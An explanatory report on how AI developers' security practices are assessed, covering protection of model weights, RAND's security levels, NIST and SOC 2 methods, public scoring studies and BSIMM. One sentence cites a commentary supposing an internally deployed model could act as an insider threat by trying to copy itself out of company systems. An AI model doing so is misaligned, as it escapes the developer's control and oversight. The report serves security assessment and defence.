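# Assessing the security practices of AI developers: inventories of practices and tests of whether they work

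## What it means for a security practice to exist and to work

A security assessment of an AI developer examines how well the company protects its models and the systems around them. The company may do the assessment itself or let outsiders do it. There are two kinds of evidence. A *practice inventory* records which practices an organisation has, based on documents, questionnaires, interviews or site visits. An *effectiveness test* checks whether a practice achieves its purpose, by exercising it, attacking it or measuring outcomes. Inventories are fairly cheap and can cover many companies, whereas tests cost more, usually need the company's consent and tend to cover only a few practices at a time. Anyone who relies on an assessment therefore needs to know how far an inventory can substitute for a test.

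Security specialists use the word *control* for any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a security failure. Here, a *safeguard* is a control that an AI developer uses against theft or misuse of its models, or against unauthorised actions by them.

### What an AI developer protects

Model *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, get more attention than any other asset. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), deals only with the theft of weights, partly for economic reasons. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a thief could run a stolen model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The weights of the largest models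 also take up terabytes, which makes their theft easier to notice or slow down than the theft of an idea.

Research secrets are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the same framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are found in source code, documents, messages and people's heads. An employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. Developers also hold user data, such as prompts, uploaded files and account details, which they should protect as carefully as any other online service should.

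The safeguards around these assets protect against theft, misuse by users, and the developer's own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, covers the first two in its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices, which it based on its members' published material and discussions with their security staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, argues that a model used inside a company could become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company's systems.

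One control can serve several purposes. A rule that two people must approve any copying of weights hinders an outside thief, a bribed engineer and a model that has acquired an engineer's credentials. But a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons does not prevent theft. So an assessor who reports that a company's safeguards "work" has to say for what purpose.

### One practice, four questions

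Two-person approval is a useful example because nearly everyone recommends some version of it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that two or more administrators cooperate on security-critical tasks. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each authorised copy of the full weights. It also recommends that the company monitor and record the copying, and that no more than 20 people be able to make copies. If a developer tells an assessor that it has this practice, four things could each be true or false.

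**Does a written rule exist?** The assessor reads the policy to find out. A written rule shows that somebody thought about the problem. It also lets the assessor judge, from the text, much of the control's *design effectiveness*, which is whether the control would achieve its purpose if staff operated it as described. For example, if the policy requires two people to approve a request for a copy but lets the requester be one of them, the design fails even if everyone follows the policy.

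An assessor can sometimes use arithmetic to judge on paper whether a practice would work. For researchers who need flexible access to weights, RAND describes a secure environment as an alternative to free copying. Each approved account could take out, say, one gigabyte a month, and there would be at most 50 such accounts. RAND also advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a compressed copy or a part of a model may still be useful to a thief. A one-terabyte model would then count as 100 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take that much, but somebody who controlled all 50 accounts would need only two months. RAND further suggests capping total output at under 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which would prevent the two-month theft. An assessor who only ticked a box for "output quota" would not learn whether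 the company had that cap.

*Coverage* is the share of relevant systems, people or routes to which a control applies. Copies of weights may sit on training machines, research servers, production servers and backups. An approval rule that applies to nine of ten storage locations has 90 percent coverage, but a thief can still take the weights from the tenth. RAND makes the same point, noting that a system that is comprehensive in every other respect can still lose its weights through a less secure copy.

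Some ways of getting a model's weights do not look like copying. RAND's examples include code that reads a single weight by its position, which an engineer can run repeatedly until they have read every weight. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) also gives its users full access to the weights. The approval software may have back doors too, such as an option to force a change through or direct access to files that the normal tools would protect.

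*Operating effectiveness* means that people operated the control as described each time, over a stated period, and the assessor needs records to check this. To find copies that nobody approved, the assessor can start from the storage system's log of copies and look for the approval behind each one. This works if the log is complete and nobody with an interest in the result can edit it. Starting from the approval forms and checking that each has two signatures would miss these copies, because they have no forms.

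**Does it stop an attacker?** An attacker can get around the procedure by taking over both approvers' accounts, tampering with the approval software, or persuading an employee to help. RAND notes that persuasion is easier than people outside intelligence work assume, because a recruiter can pose as anyone, including someone whose cause the employee already supports. The direct way to test whether the practice stops an attacker is an *attack exercise* (or red-team exercise), an authorised attempt to defeat the organisation's defences.

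An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A small team may always have a colleague check its copying without having written the rule down. A company may have a flawless approval log but have forgotten about a backup. A failed attack doesn't necessarily show that the practice being tested works, because another control may have stopped the attack.

### How assessors gather and label their evidence

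The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known guide to assessing individual controls, Special Publication 800-53A. NIST describes the guide's procedures as a way to verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. When NIST announced the draft of the current revision in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls* (2021), it warned that control assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results", or paperwork to get through an audit.

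The guide has three methods. The online notes *800-53a* reproduce its definitions:

- To *examine* is to review, inspect, observe, study or analyse documents, mechanisms or activities.
- To *interview* is to hold discussions with individuals or groups in the organisation.
- To *test* is to exercise a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compare what happens with what should happen.

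For two-person approval, the assessor might examine the policy and the copy log, interview the approvers about what they check, and submit a request with only one approval to see whether the software refuses it. That last step is a test in NIST's sense and is useful, but it involves no adversary. A refusal shows that the software enforces the rule for ordinary requests, but not what would happen if someone stole the second approver's credentials.

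NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which gives worked examples for an older edition of the guide, defines basic, focused and comprehensive levels for the depth and breadth with which an assessor applies each method. At the basic level, the assessor gives a document a high-level read, looking for required content and obvious errors. At the comprehensive level, the assessor analyses whether the document is correct, complete and consistent. NIST also calls breadth "coverage", meaning how large a sample of documents, people or machines the assessor looks at. This differs from the coverage of a control, which is how much of the company the control reaches. An assessor can inspect every machine on a list and still miss a control's main gap because the list omits a machine. Readers therefore learn very little from "we examined the access policy" unless the assessor also says how thoroughly they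 examined it and what they checked it against.

A companion guide deals with numbers. Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024), in *Measurement Guide for Information Security*, sort security measures into four types:

- *Implementation* measures track how far a control is in place, for instance the percentage of systems whose password settings match the policy.
- *Effectiveness* measures evaluate how well controls are working and whether they meet the desired outcomes.
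- *Efficiency* measures deal with time: how fast a control gives useful feedback, and how fast people then fix the problem.
- *Impact* measures put security in terms of the organisation's mission, such as the cost of incidents, fines, or public trust gained or lost.

For controls on copying model weights, an implementation measure would be the percentage of storage locations behind the approval gate. An effectiveness measure would be the share of simulated thefts that the gate blocks, and an efficiency measure would be the minutes between an unapproved copy and an alarm. Schroeder and colleagues say that organisations never fully retire implementation measures, because they record what exists, but that the emphasis should broaden to the other types once the implementation measures are complete. They add that establishing effectiveness may take several data points. Implementation figures are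 easier to produce, so a report can end up with many of them and little evidence of whether the practices work, even if nobody intended this.

Commercial customers more often see a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a *Type 1* report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A *Type 2* report covers a period, often six months or a year, and the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively throughout it. Type 2 is therefore stronger evidence. Both types cover only the system that the company's management has described, so the opinion doesn't apply to a research cluster left out of that description. Neither type requires the auditor to attack anything.

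The table sets these labels against the four questions.

| Question about the practice | Method (SP 800-53A) | Measure (SP 800-55) | SOC 2 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a written rule exist? | Examine documents | Implementation, as yes or no | Type 1 or Type 2 |
| Does it cover every route? | Examine configurations, interview staff, test for routes missing from the list | Implementation, as a percentage | Either type, within the system described |
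| Do staff operate it each time? | Examine logs, observe or interview staff, test samples | Implementation tracked over time; effectiveness | Type 2 only |
| Does it stop an attacker? | Test, with an adversary | Effectiveness; efficiency where speed decides the outcome; impact after a breach | Neither type on its own |

### RAND's five security levels

None of these labels specifies which attacker a company should be able to stop. Discussions of AI security usually use RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5 and defines each level by the attackers that a system should withstand. The scale grades defences, unlike the proposed AI Assurance Levels, which grade the confidence that an audit deserves. For every level, RAND also published a *benchmark*, a list of measures that it estimates to be the minimum for reaching that level. Each benchmark includes the measures of the levels below and adds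 its own, including some form of testing.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Some of the testing in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Internal review at least once a year |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Review and penetration test by an accredited outside firm |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A well-funded elite outside team with staff credentials, system design and code |
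| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Automated and manual attempts to take the weights out |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for software flaws that nobody has yet reported |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but a system at SL5, the highest level, only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024, RAND judged that no organisation could yet achieve SL5.

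The levels are based on structured expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people (the report's conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest came from national security agencies, the security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats. With their help, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by capability and listed 38 ways to steal weights. To be listed, a method generally needed evidence of real-world use, testimony from several experts that such use had happened out of public view, or a majority view that it was new but likely. The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), revised the scores over several rounds and debated them in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the published scores are a rough "center of mass" of opinion.

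The authors assigned each defence against an attack to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. They then adjusted the lists in further rounds of consultation to account for how measures interact and the need for several layers of defence.

The scores generally estimate how readily an attacker could steal from an average technology company with light defences, roughly SL1. RAND's method did not include scoring the same attacks against a company that had adopted the SL3 or SL4 list, or testing those lists. The link between attacks and attackers is fairly well documented, but the link between the measures and the protection they give rests on the experts' judgement, and the experts differed. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over details at SL3. On the upper levels, some thought the SL3 list was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system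 could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also agreed more about which measures belong on each list than about which ones give the most protection, which is a problem for any assessor who wants to score a company by counting its measures.

RAND says, with good reason, that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An attacker needs only one open route, and extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in the defences against another, so a company that has implemented 95 percent of a list may have most of the protection or hardly any. The lists also go out of date. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives a company seven days to install critical updates on production systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from discovery of a software flaw to a confirmed exploit at 9.7 months in 2022 and ten hours in 2026.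 If those figures are roughly right, a company could meet the seven-day deadline every time and still leave its servers open to attack for most of a week. The same commentary places frontier AI companies broadly at SL3, but this is its author's judgement, not a test result.

A list of practices is better at revealing weak security than at proving strong security. RAND suggests using a benchmark to see whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect or is meeting the same goals in a slightly different way. Many missing measures suggest weak security. A company with every measure in place has done what a group of experts in 2024 thought necessary to protect against theft of model weights, but this doesn't show how well it prevents misuse by users, which RAND left out of scope.

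Others have since begun to turn the top level into firm requirements, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first revision of such a standard. Someone still has to check that developers meet these requirements. A separate RAND study, which drew on compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, lists security requirements and verification of compliance separately among the things a working regime needs, along with capable institutions and enforcement.

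## Scores from public documents and company questionnaires

Outside researchers can start checking a developer's security practices even if the company would never let them in. They read what the company has published, sometimes send it questions, and turn what they find into a score. The main difficulty is that the score reflects both what the company does and what it chooses to tell the public.

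### How documents become a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the US government between July 2023 and July 2024. The commitments included testing models by attacking them, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The White House set out the commitments in a three-page document that gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept them.

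The researchers therefore had to write the criteria themselves. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. Three of them concern model weights: whether the company keeps weights in a suitably secure environment, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff whose jobs require it.

They then searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and policies. An AI search tool helped them find more documents, which they reviewed by hand. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score by deciding what to publish.

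Two members of the research team independently graded all 480 combinations of company and indicator. A 1 meant the documents were enough to show that the company met the indicator, and a 0 meant the search had found no such documents. The two graders agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but slightly more than half of the final scores were 1s, so two people assigning 1s at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Even with narrow yes-or-no questions, the graders had to use a lot of judgement.

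A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators that it met. The average was 53.3 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 percent and Apple lowest at 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent and the other ten companies 40.7 percent. The graders treated Forum membership as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators, but these can account for less than 7 percentage points of the gap. The rest may be because Forum members have better practices, or just because they publish more.

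Points awarded by default distort the scores more. When a company's main models didn't generate audio or images, the graders gave the company all four points for watermarking (marking AI-made content so that people can recognise it). This made watermarking the highest-scoring commitment, at 92.2 percent. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way.

Protection of model weights had the lowest average score of any commitment, and this figure also depends on a default. The average is 17 percent in the paper's abstract, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but 22.9 percent in the main text. The difference comes from the data company Palantir. In the detailed score table, the graders gave it all three points because, to their knowledge, it did not develop frontier models. With those points, the 16 companies have 11 of a possible 48, or 22.9 percent. Without them, the total is 8, or 16.7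 percent. The lower figure is the better one to quote, because Palantir's points are not evidence that it protects model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google each met one, and no other company met any.

### What a zero means

Judging by the graders' notes, these results are not good evidence that 11 companies left their most valuable files unprotected.

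| Company | What the graders found in public documents | Weight-security points (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two-party controls and other protections aimed at weights; an insider risk programme; access tools, but not specifically for weights | 2 |
| OpenAI | Secure research environments; an internal service that controls access to weights | 2 |
| Google | Access controls that admit only necessary personnel | 1 |
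| Cohere | A SOC 2 report; access to cloud infrastructure only for employees whose role requires it | 0 |
| IBM | Related security services for clients, with no clear statement that IBM uses them for its own models | 0 |
| Palantir | Nothing cited; not a frontier developer | 3, by default |

The graders gave Cohere no credit for its disclosure because they required controls specific to model weights, not general cloud security. That rule makes sense because a company can secure its cloud accounts well and still let too many researchers copy the weights. But the graders gave Google a point for a statement that, at least in their own summary, sounds much like the one they rejected from Cohere. IBM's zero is also odd. The company sells security services and may well use them itself, but the graders couldn't find a document in which it clearly claimed to.

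Some of the zeros probably have little to do with theft. The graders judged each company on its flagship model, which was Llama 3.3 for Meta and Stable Diffusion 3.5 for Stability AI. Anyone could download the weights of both models, so nobody needed to steal them. The original commitment covered only proprietary and unreleased weights. Meta still had reason to protect a model before its release.

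How much a zero reveals depends on how often companies that have a practice disclose it. Suppose an assessor starts with a probability *p* that the company has the practice, and that a company with the practice discloses it with probability *d*. If no company claims a practice it lacks, then after finding nothing the assessor should believe that the company has the practice with probability

P(practice | silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

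As an invented example, let *p* be 80 percent. If nine in ten companies with the practice disclose it, silence lowers the assessor's estimate to 29 percent, but if only three in ten do, it lowers the estimate only to 74 percent. All 16 companies had published something about what their models could do, so silence on that subject would have been strong evidence that a company lacked the practice. For insider threat programmes, the graders found documentation from only Anthropic. It's hard to tell from this whether such programmes are rare or just rarely disclosed, and the score is the same in both cases.

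Companies can also have good reasons to withhold information. Wang and colleagues accept that full transparency about how a company protects its weights could undermine the protection. But they argue that because at least one company met each of the three indicators, the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

That reply is convincing when the question is only whether a practice exists. An attacker learns little from hearing that a company has an insider threat programme, because a sensible attacker already assumes it has one. Knowing which behaviour sets off an alarm would be much more useful. Secrecy is therefore a weak excuse for a zero on a checklist like this one, which asks only whether a practice exists, but a much better excuse for withholding the details an assessor would need to judge whether the practice works. As a result, the facts a company can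 safely publish tend to be the ones that reveal least about effectiveness.

### A panel of experts in place of a checklist

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses grades from experts rather than a count of yes-or-no answers. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

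The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, news reports and outside research. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven experts, most of them academics, then received the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they were assigned. They could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged their grades to get each company's domain scores, then averaged those to get its overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

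An expert can notice a gap in a well-written policy that a yes-or-no indicator would not capture, but a panel's judgement is harder to reproduce. Someone who doubts one of Wang and colleagues' scores can check it against the document it was based on. Readers of the Index can see the evidence given to the experts and some of their comments, but can't work out how the experts got from that evidence to the grade.

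The Index "cannot assess critical practices" for protecting model weights, the institute says, because companies rarely disclose them. It instead covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks that their models pose. This is a different subject, since a company could test thoroughly whether its model helps hackers and still store the weights carelessly. The institute adds that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

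Averaging grades across different areas also makes the Index less useful for judging security. Anthropic's overall grade of C+ combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's preparations for extreme risks from future systems. Averaging may be a reasonable way to grade conduct in general, but it would be a poor way to grade security, because an excellent whistleblowing policy doesn't secure an exposed server. A company's rank in the Index is therefore not a measure of how hard its models are to steal.

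### Who answers a questionnaire

Questionnaires can bring out facts that companies haven't published. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | No |
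| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No |

Every company that answered the survey ranks above every company that didn't, although Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are practically tied. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer questions about them. Answering may also raise a company's score by giving the panel more evidence, and it counts directly because taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition in which it stopped answering, which fits either explanation.

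The group of respondents also changes between editions. In the summer 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute (2025) lists responses from three of seven companies: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not answer that time. Only OpenAI and Z.ai answered both surveys, so anyone using them to see whether practices had improved would be comparing different sets of companies.

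Missing answers limit what a survey can establish even if every answer is honest. If all five companies that responded in 2026 had reported the same practice, the share of all nine companies with that practice could still be anywhere from 56 percent, if none of the other four had it, to 100 percent, if all four did. With so few companies, the only way to narrow that range is to get more of them to answer.

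Surveys of larger populations need a *sampling frame*, a list of all the organisations the survey is meant to describe. A government that wants to know how businesses secure their AI systems can draw a random sample from a business register and estimate, with a known margin of error, how common a practice is. A survey that anyone can fill in online doesn't allow this, because nobody knows who the respondents represent. The frame also lets surveyors see who didn't answer, for example whether small firms failed to respond more often than large ones, and partly adjust the results.

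Non-response can bias a survey even when the sample is random. If a government samples 200 companies, 80 reply, and 60 of those say that they restrict access to model weights, the reported figure would be 75 percent. The true figure for the sample would be 30 percent if all 120 companies that didn't reply lacked the practice, and 90 percent if they all had it. The usual margin of error covers only the random variation from sampling, so it would leave out most of this range. Security surveys are likely to overstate how common a practice is, because a company that has neglected it has less reason to answer questions about it.

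Self-reporting adds a different kind of error, which a larger sample doesn't reduce. The person who fills in the form may know the official policy but not the exceptions that engineers have made to it. Two companies may also interpret "restricts access" differently, so that both say they do it even though one admits 2,000 employees and the other 12. Good questions have answers that the respondent can look up, such as how many accounts could read the full weights on a given date. The answer may still be wrong, but somebody can later check it against the access records.

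Wang and colleagues compare their results with those of an *MIT Technology Review* journalist, who asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments what they had done and heard back from six. The two sets of findings largely agree, but both rely on information from the companies, so their agreement doesn't rule out exaggeration.

### Holding companies to what they have published

Public documents have one advantage over confidential answers, because anyone can quote them later. If a company writes that two people must approve every copy of its weights, and a breach shows that one engineer could make a copy alone, the company has to explain the difference. Its staff can also read the claim and object if they know it is false. This gives a company some reason to be careful about what it publishes, even when nobody checks at the time.

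METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintains *Published company policies*, an index of the safety policies in which developers set out how they plan to deal with severe risks from their models. The index is intended to help people compare and criticise these policies. METR also publishes *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025 according to the most recent listing. *Common Elements* sorts the policies' contents into nine shared elements and illustrates them with excerpts, but it does not grade the companies.

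METR describes the accountability element as "intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms", and states that indexing a policy does not amount to endorsing it. It also warns that policies with the same elements can differ a good deal. Nvidia and Cohere concentrate on risks in particular fields of use, while xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. The presence of an accountability section in two companies' policies is therefore almost no evidence that their oversight is equally strong. The work is useful as an inventory of promises, and an assessor can use it to decide what to ask each company for, but it contains no evidence that anybody kept the promises. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published such frameworks in 2025 and cautioned that implementation could be mixed.

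The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger points. Outsiders could notice the change because the companies had put the pledges in writing, but this did not prevent the companies from retreating. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

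The four companies that backed away from their pledges seem to have suffered little for it. They still hold the top four places in the Index, partly because several of their competitors have no published framework to back away from. An assessor who penalises only broken promises would favour companies that make none. The Index avoids this by also giving low grades for missing frameworks.

It is also impossible to hold a company to a vague claim. Wang and colleagues quote a company that wrote, "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models". It's hard to imagine evidence that would prove this false. Companies also grade themselves generously. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with others because it had published material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce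 gave itself credit for a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

### Bare claims and justified claims

A company can make claims about its security without proving them. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing severe risks, sets out levels of protection, one of which is the *ASL-2 Security Standard*. If Anthropic wrote only that it met this standard, readers would know which standard it claimed to meet but would have to trust that it did.

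The documents that Wang and colleagues credited give more detail. They list an insider risk programme, two-party controls, and recognised practices for developing software securely and guarding against tampering in its supply chain. This is better than a label because a reader can judge whether these are the right measures and notice what is missing. The graders withheld the point for restricting access to model weights because the policy discussed tools for managing access without specifically stating that Anthropic restricted access to the weights. But they gave Anthropic the point for secure storage while recording that it "is implementing" its two-party controls. Controls that a company is still introducing may cover only some of its storage systems.

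A justified claim would give readers reasons to believe that the measures achieve their purpose. For two-party control, Anthropic would need to name the attackers it had in mind, say which copies of the weights the control covered and since when, and report any exceptions and test results. It would also need to say who had checked this and whether that person could see the original logs. Some of these details belong in a confidential report, but the company could publish the conclusion, the checker's name and the scope of the check.

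The same goes for RAND's security levels. A developer can claim to have implemented the SL3 list based on an inventory of its practices. To claim that it is at SL3, it also needs grounds for thinking that an attack by a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee would probably fail.

Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and matches them to what it has done. Wang and colleagues recommend this approach, which other companies could copy, but they point out that the page reflects the company's own view of its progress and doesn't establish that Anthropic meets their standard or the White House's. The page makes an assessor's work easier because the assessor can check a list of claims instead of searching through hundreds of documents.

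### When companies have to answer

Most of the problems with questionnaires arise because companies can ignore them. A regulator with legal powers can require answers. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can request documents and information from developers of general-purpose AI models and fine those that refuse or give misleading answers.

A blank answer in a voluntary survey might reflect caution, lack of time or a missing practice, and the researcher cannot find out which. When a regulator has the legal power to require answers, a company that doesn't respond is breaking the law, and the regulator can pursue it until it replies. Companies with the worst practices, which have the most reason to skip a voluntary survey, must therefore answer too. The regulator also chooses the questions and can ask every company the same ones, with the same definitions, so the answers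 are comparable.

Confidentiality matters almost as much. A company would be foolish to publish how it detects unauthorised copying, but it can explain this to a regulator that is obliged to protect the information. The need to keep the information from the public is then no longer a reason to tell nobody. The regulator also becomes a target for spies, so it should ask for no more detail than it needs and store the answers securely.

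The answers remain the company's own account, however. Penalties discourage lies but do little about honest mistakes, such as when a security chief leaves out a forgotten backup because they don't know it exists. Penalties may also make the answers less informative, because lawyers will draft them to avoid any statement that could turn out to be wrong. An answer like "We maintain appropriate access controls" is unlikely to lead to a fine, but it is almost useless to a regulator. A regulator can learn more by requesting records the company produced for its own use, such as last month's log of weight copies or the unedited report of an attack exercise, because staff wrote them before they knew a regulator would read them.

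## Interviews and site visits across many organisations

If a company says that it restricts access to its model weights, an interviewer can ask how many people still have access and why they need it. The most developed practice inventory that relies on interviews is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a study of how organisations try to make their software secure. It began in 2008 and is now run by the security company Black Duck, whose latest edition (2026) covers 111 organisations. BSIMM deals with software in general rather than AI in particular, but it has run long enough to show what interviews can establish.

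### From an interview to a scorecard

McGraw, Chess and Migues, three software security specialists, started the project by choosing nine companies from at least 35 that they knew had a software security programme (*Software [In]security*). Seven of the nine agreed to be named, among them Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Wells Fargo.

The *BSIMM Foundations Report* (2022) by Synopsys, which ran the project before Black Duck, describes what the researchers did next. They used their own knowledge to draw up a framework of 12 areas, such as training, code review and penetration testing (having people try to break in). They then interviewed the executive in charge of software security at each company and identified 110 activities from the interviews. They made a scorecard of the activities each company carried out, asked the company to check it, and corrected it.

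The researchers had a firm rule that the list could include only activities they had observed in the field. RAND's benchmarks for protecting model weights have no such rule, so they can include measures that experts consider necessary even if no company has adopted them. In the first edition of the list, however, "observed" mostly meant that an executive had described the activity and the researchers had believed the description.

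McGraw and colleagues advise interviewers to discuss the whole programme before turning to the list, because they noticed early on that people reporting on their own programmes tended to rewrite history. An activity would start as a good idea, become something the company had once tried, and end up as something it had always done.

An activity scores 1 on the scorecard if enough of the organisation does it, if it is formal enough for staff to repeat it consistently, and if it goes deep enough to manage the risk. Assessors consider design effectiveness when they apply the last condition, but they judge it from a conversation and don't test it. The score also doesn't show differences of degree, so a company that reviews code in most of its projects could get the same 1 as a company that reviews code in all of them.

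Firms can return for another assessment, and the organisers drop those whose data is too old. For the 2022 edition, Synopsys added 27 firms, dropped 25 and reassessed 17. By then the project had assessed 254 firms in all.

### Changes in the pool and the list

| Edition | Firms | Activities on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (2009) | 9 | 110 |
| 12th (2021) | 128 | 122 |
| 13th (2022) | 130 | 125 |
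| 15th (2025) | 121 | 128 |
| 16th (2026) | 111 | 128 |

The pool had already reached 120 firms in the ninth edition, according to Synopsys (2018), and it has shrunk since 2023. The firms in the 2022 edition had about 410,000 developers, compared with 223,700 in the newest edition. Trends between editions therefore reflect both changes inside companies and changes in which companies take part.

New activities cause a different problem, because they can look rarer than they are. Each one starts with a count of zero, since the organisers have seen it somewhere but haven't yet scored anyone on it. The 12th edition introduced an activity for handling reports of software flaws from outsiders, and a year later 20 of the 130 firms, or 15 percent, had credit for it. Synopsys had measured only 44 firms in that year. If all 20 were among those 44, the share among firms that assessors had asked was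 45 percent. Anyone who uses BSIMM to judge how common a recent practice is should check when assessors began to ask about it.

### What the counts can establish

BSIMM is most useful for measuring how common a practice is among its participants, particularly when it lists a weak version of the practice separately from a strong one. In the 2022 edition, 117 of 130 firms had security checkpoints in their software development, the most common activity of all. A firm could get credit for having checkpoints without enforcing their conditions. Enforcement was a separate activity, and only 63 firms got credit for it. A customer who asked all 130 firms whether they had security checkpoints would have heard "yes" from nine in ten, but at many of those firms a project could fail the check and still go ahead.

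Growth figures are hard to interpret without the number of firms behind them. Synopsys reported 175 percent growth in one activity, finding and fixing every occurrence of a flaw discovered in running software. The scorecard credits 11 firms with this activity, up from four.

The data can also show how programmes differ by sector. McGraw and colleagues expected to need separate models for software vendors and financial firms, but the two groups overlapped broadly. The vendors put more emphasis on testing, and the financial firms slightly more on compliance and training. However, each group had only four firms. McGraw and colleagues also scored each area by the most advanced activity a firm carried out in it, even if the firm did few of the simpler ones, which could easily make two different programmes look alike. Later editions compare sectors across more firms.

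Older programmes tend to include more activities. In 2022, programmes up to 18 months old typically had about 33. Black Duck's *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, a data sheet with the scorecard for the 15th edition, shows that firms with higher scores tend to have older programmes and to have gone through more assessments. Some of this is probably real growth, but firms also learn from a first assessment what earns credit, and a firm whose programme has stalled has less reason to book another assessment.

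Finally, the list shows what is feasible. McGraw and colleagues found only ten of the 110 activities at all nine companies, but they found every activity at one or more. A single counterexample refutes a developer's claim that no large engineering organisation could run a certain control, though a smaller or poorer company might not be able to afford it.

### Forty activities and fifty

A BSIMM score is easy to misread as a measure of security. The table compares two invented firms, A and B, on real BSIMM activities. The second column gives the number of firms credited with each activity in the 15th edition.

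| Activity | Firms with credit (of 121) | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security for computers and networks | 102 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside penetration testers | 104 | 1 | 0 |
| Test results go into the system for tracking defects | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| Protection of code against tampering | 51 | 1 | 0 |
| Software security events for staff | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Annual refresher training | 29 | 0 | 1 |
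| Security programme used in marketing | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewards for progress in training | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten other activities, mostly training and paperwork | – | 0 | 10 |
| Activities that both firms carry out | – | 36 | 36 |
| **Total** | | **40** | **50** |

Firm B has the higher score, but an intruder looking for a badly configured server will probably have more success there. It has no basic protection that an assessor could credit, and it hasn't hired outsiders to look for weaknesses before an intruder does. Its extra training may well prevent other attacks. The score gives each activity one point, so a marketing campaign counts as much as a locked-down server.

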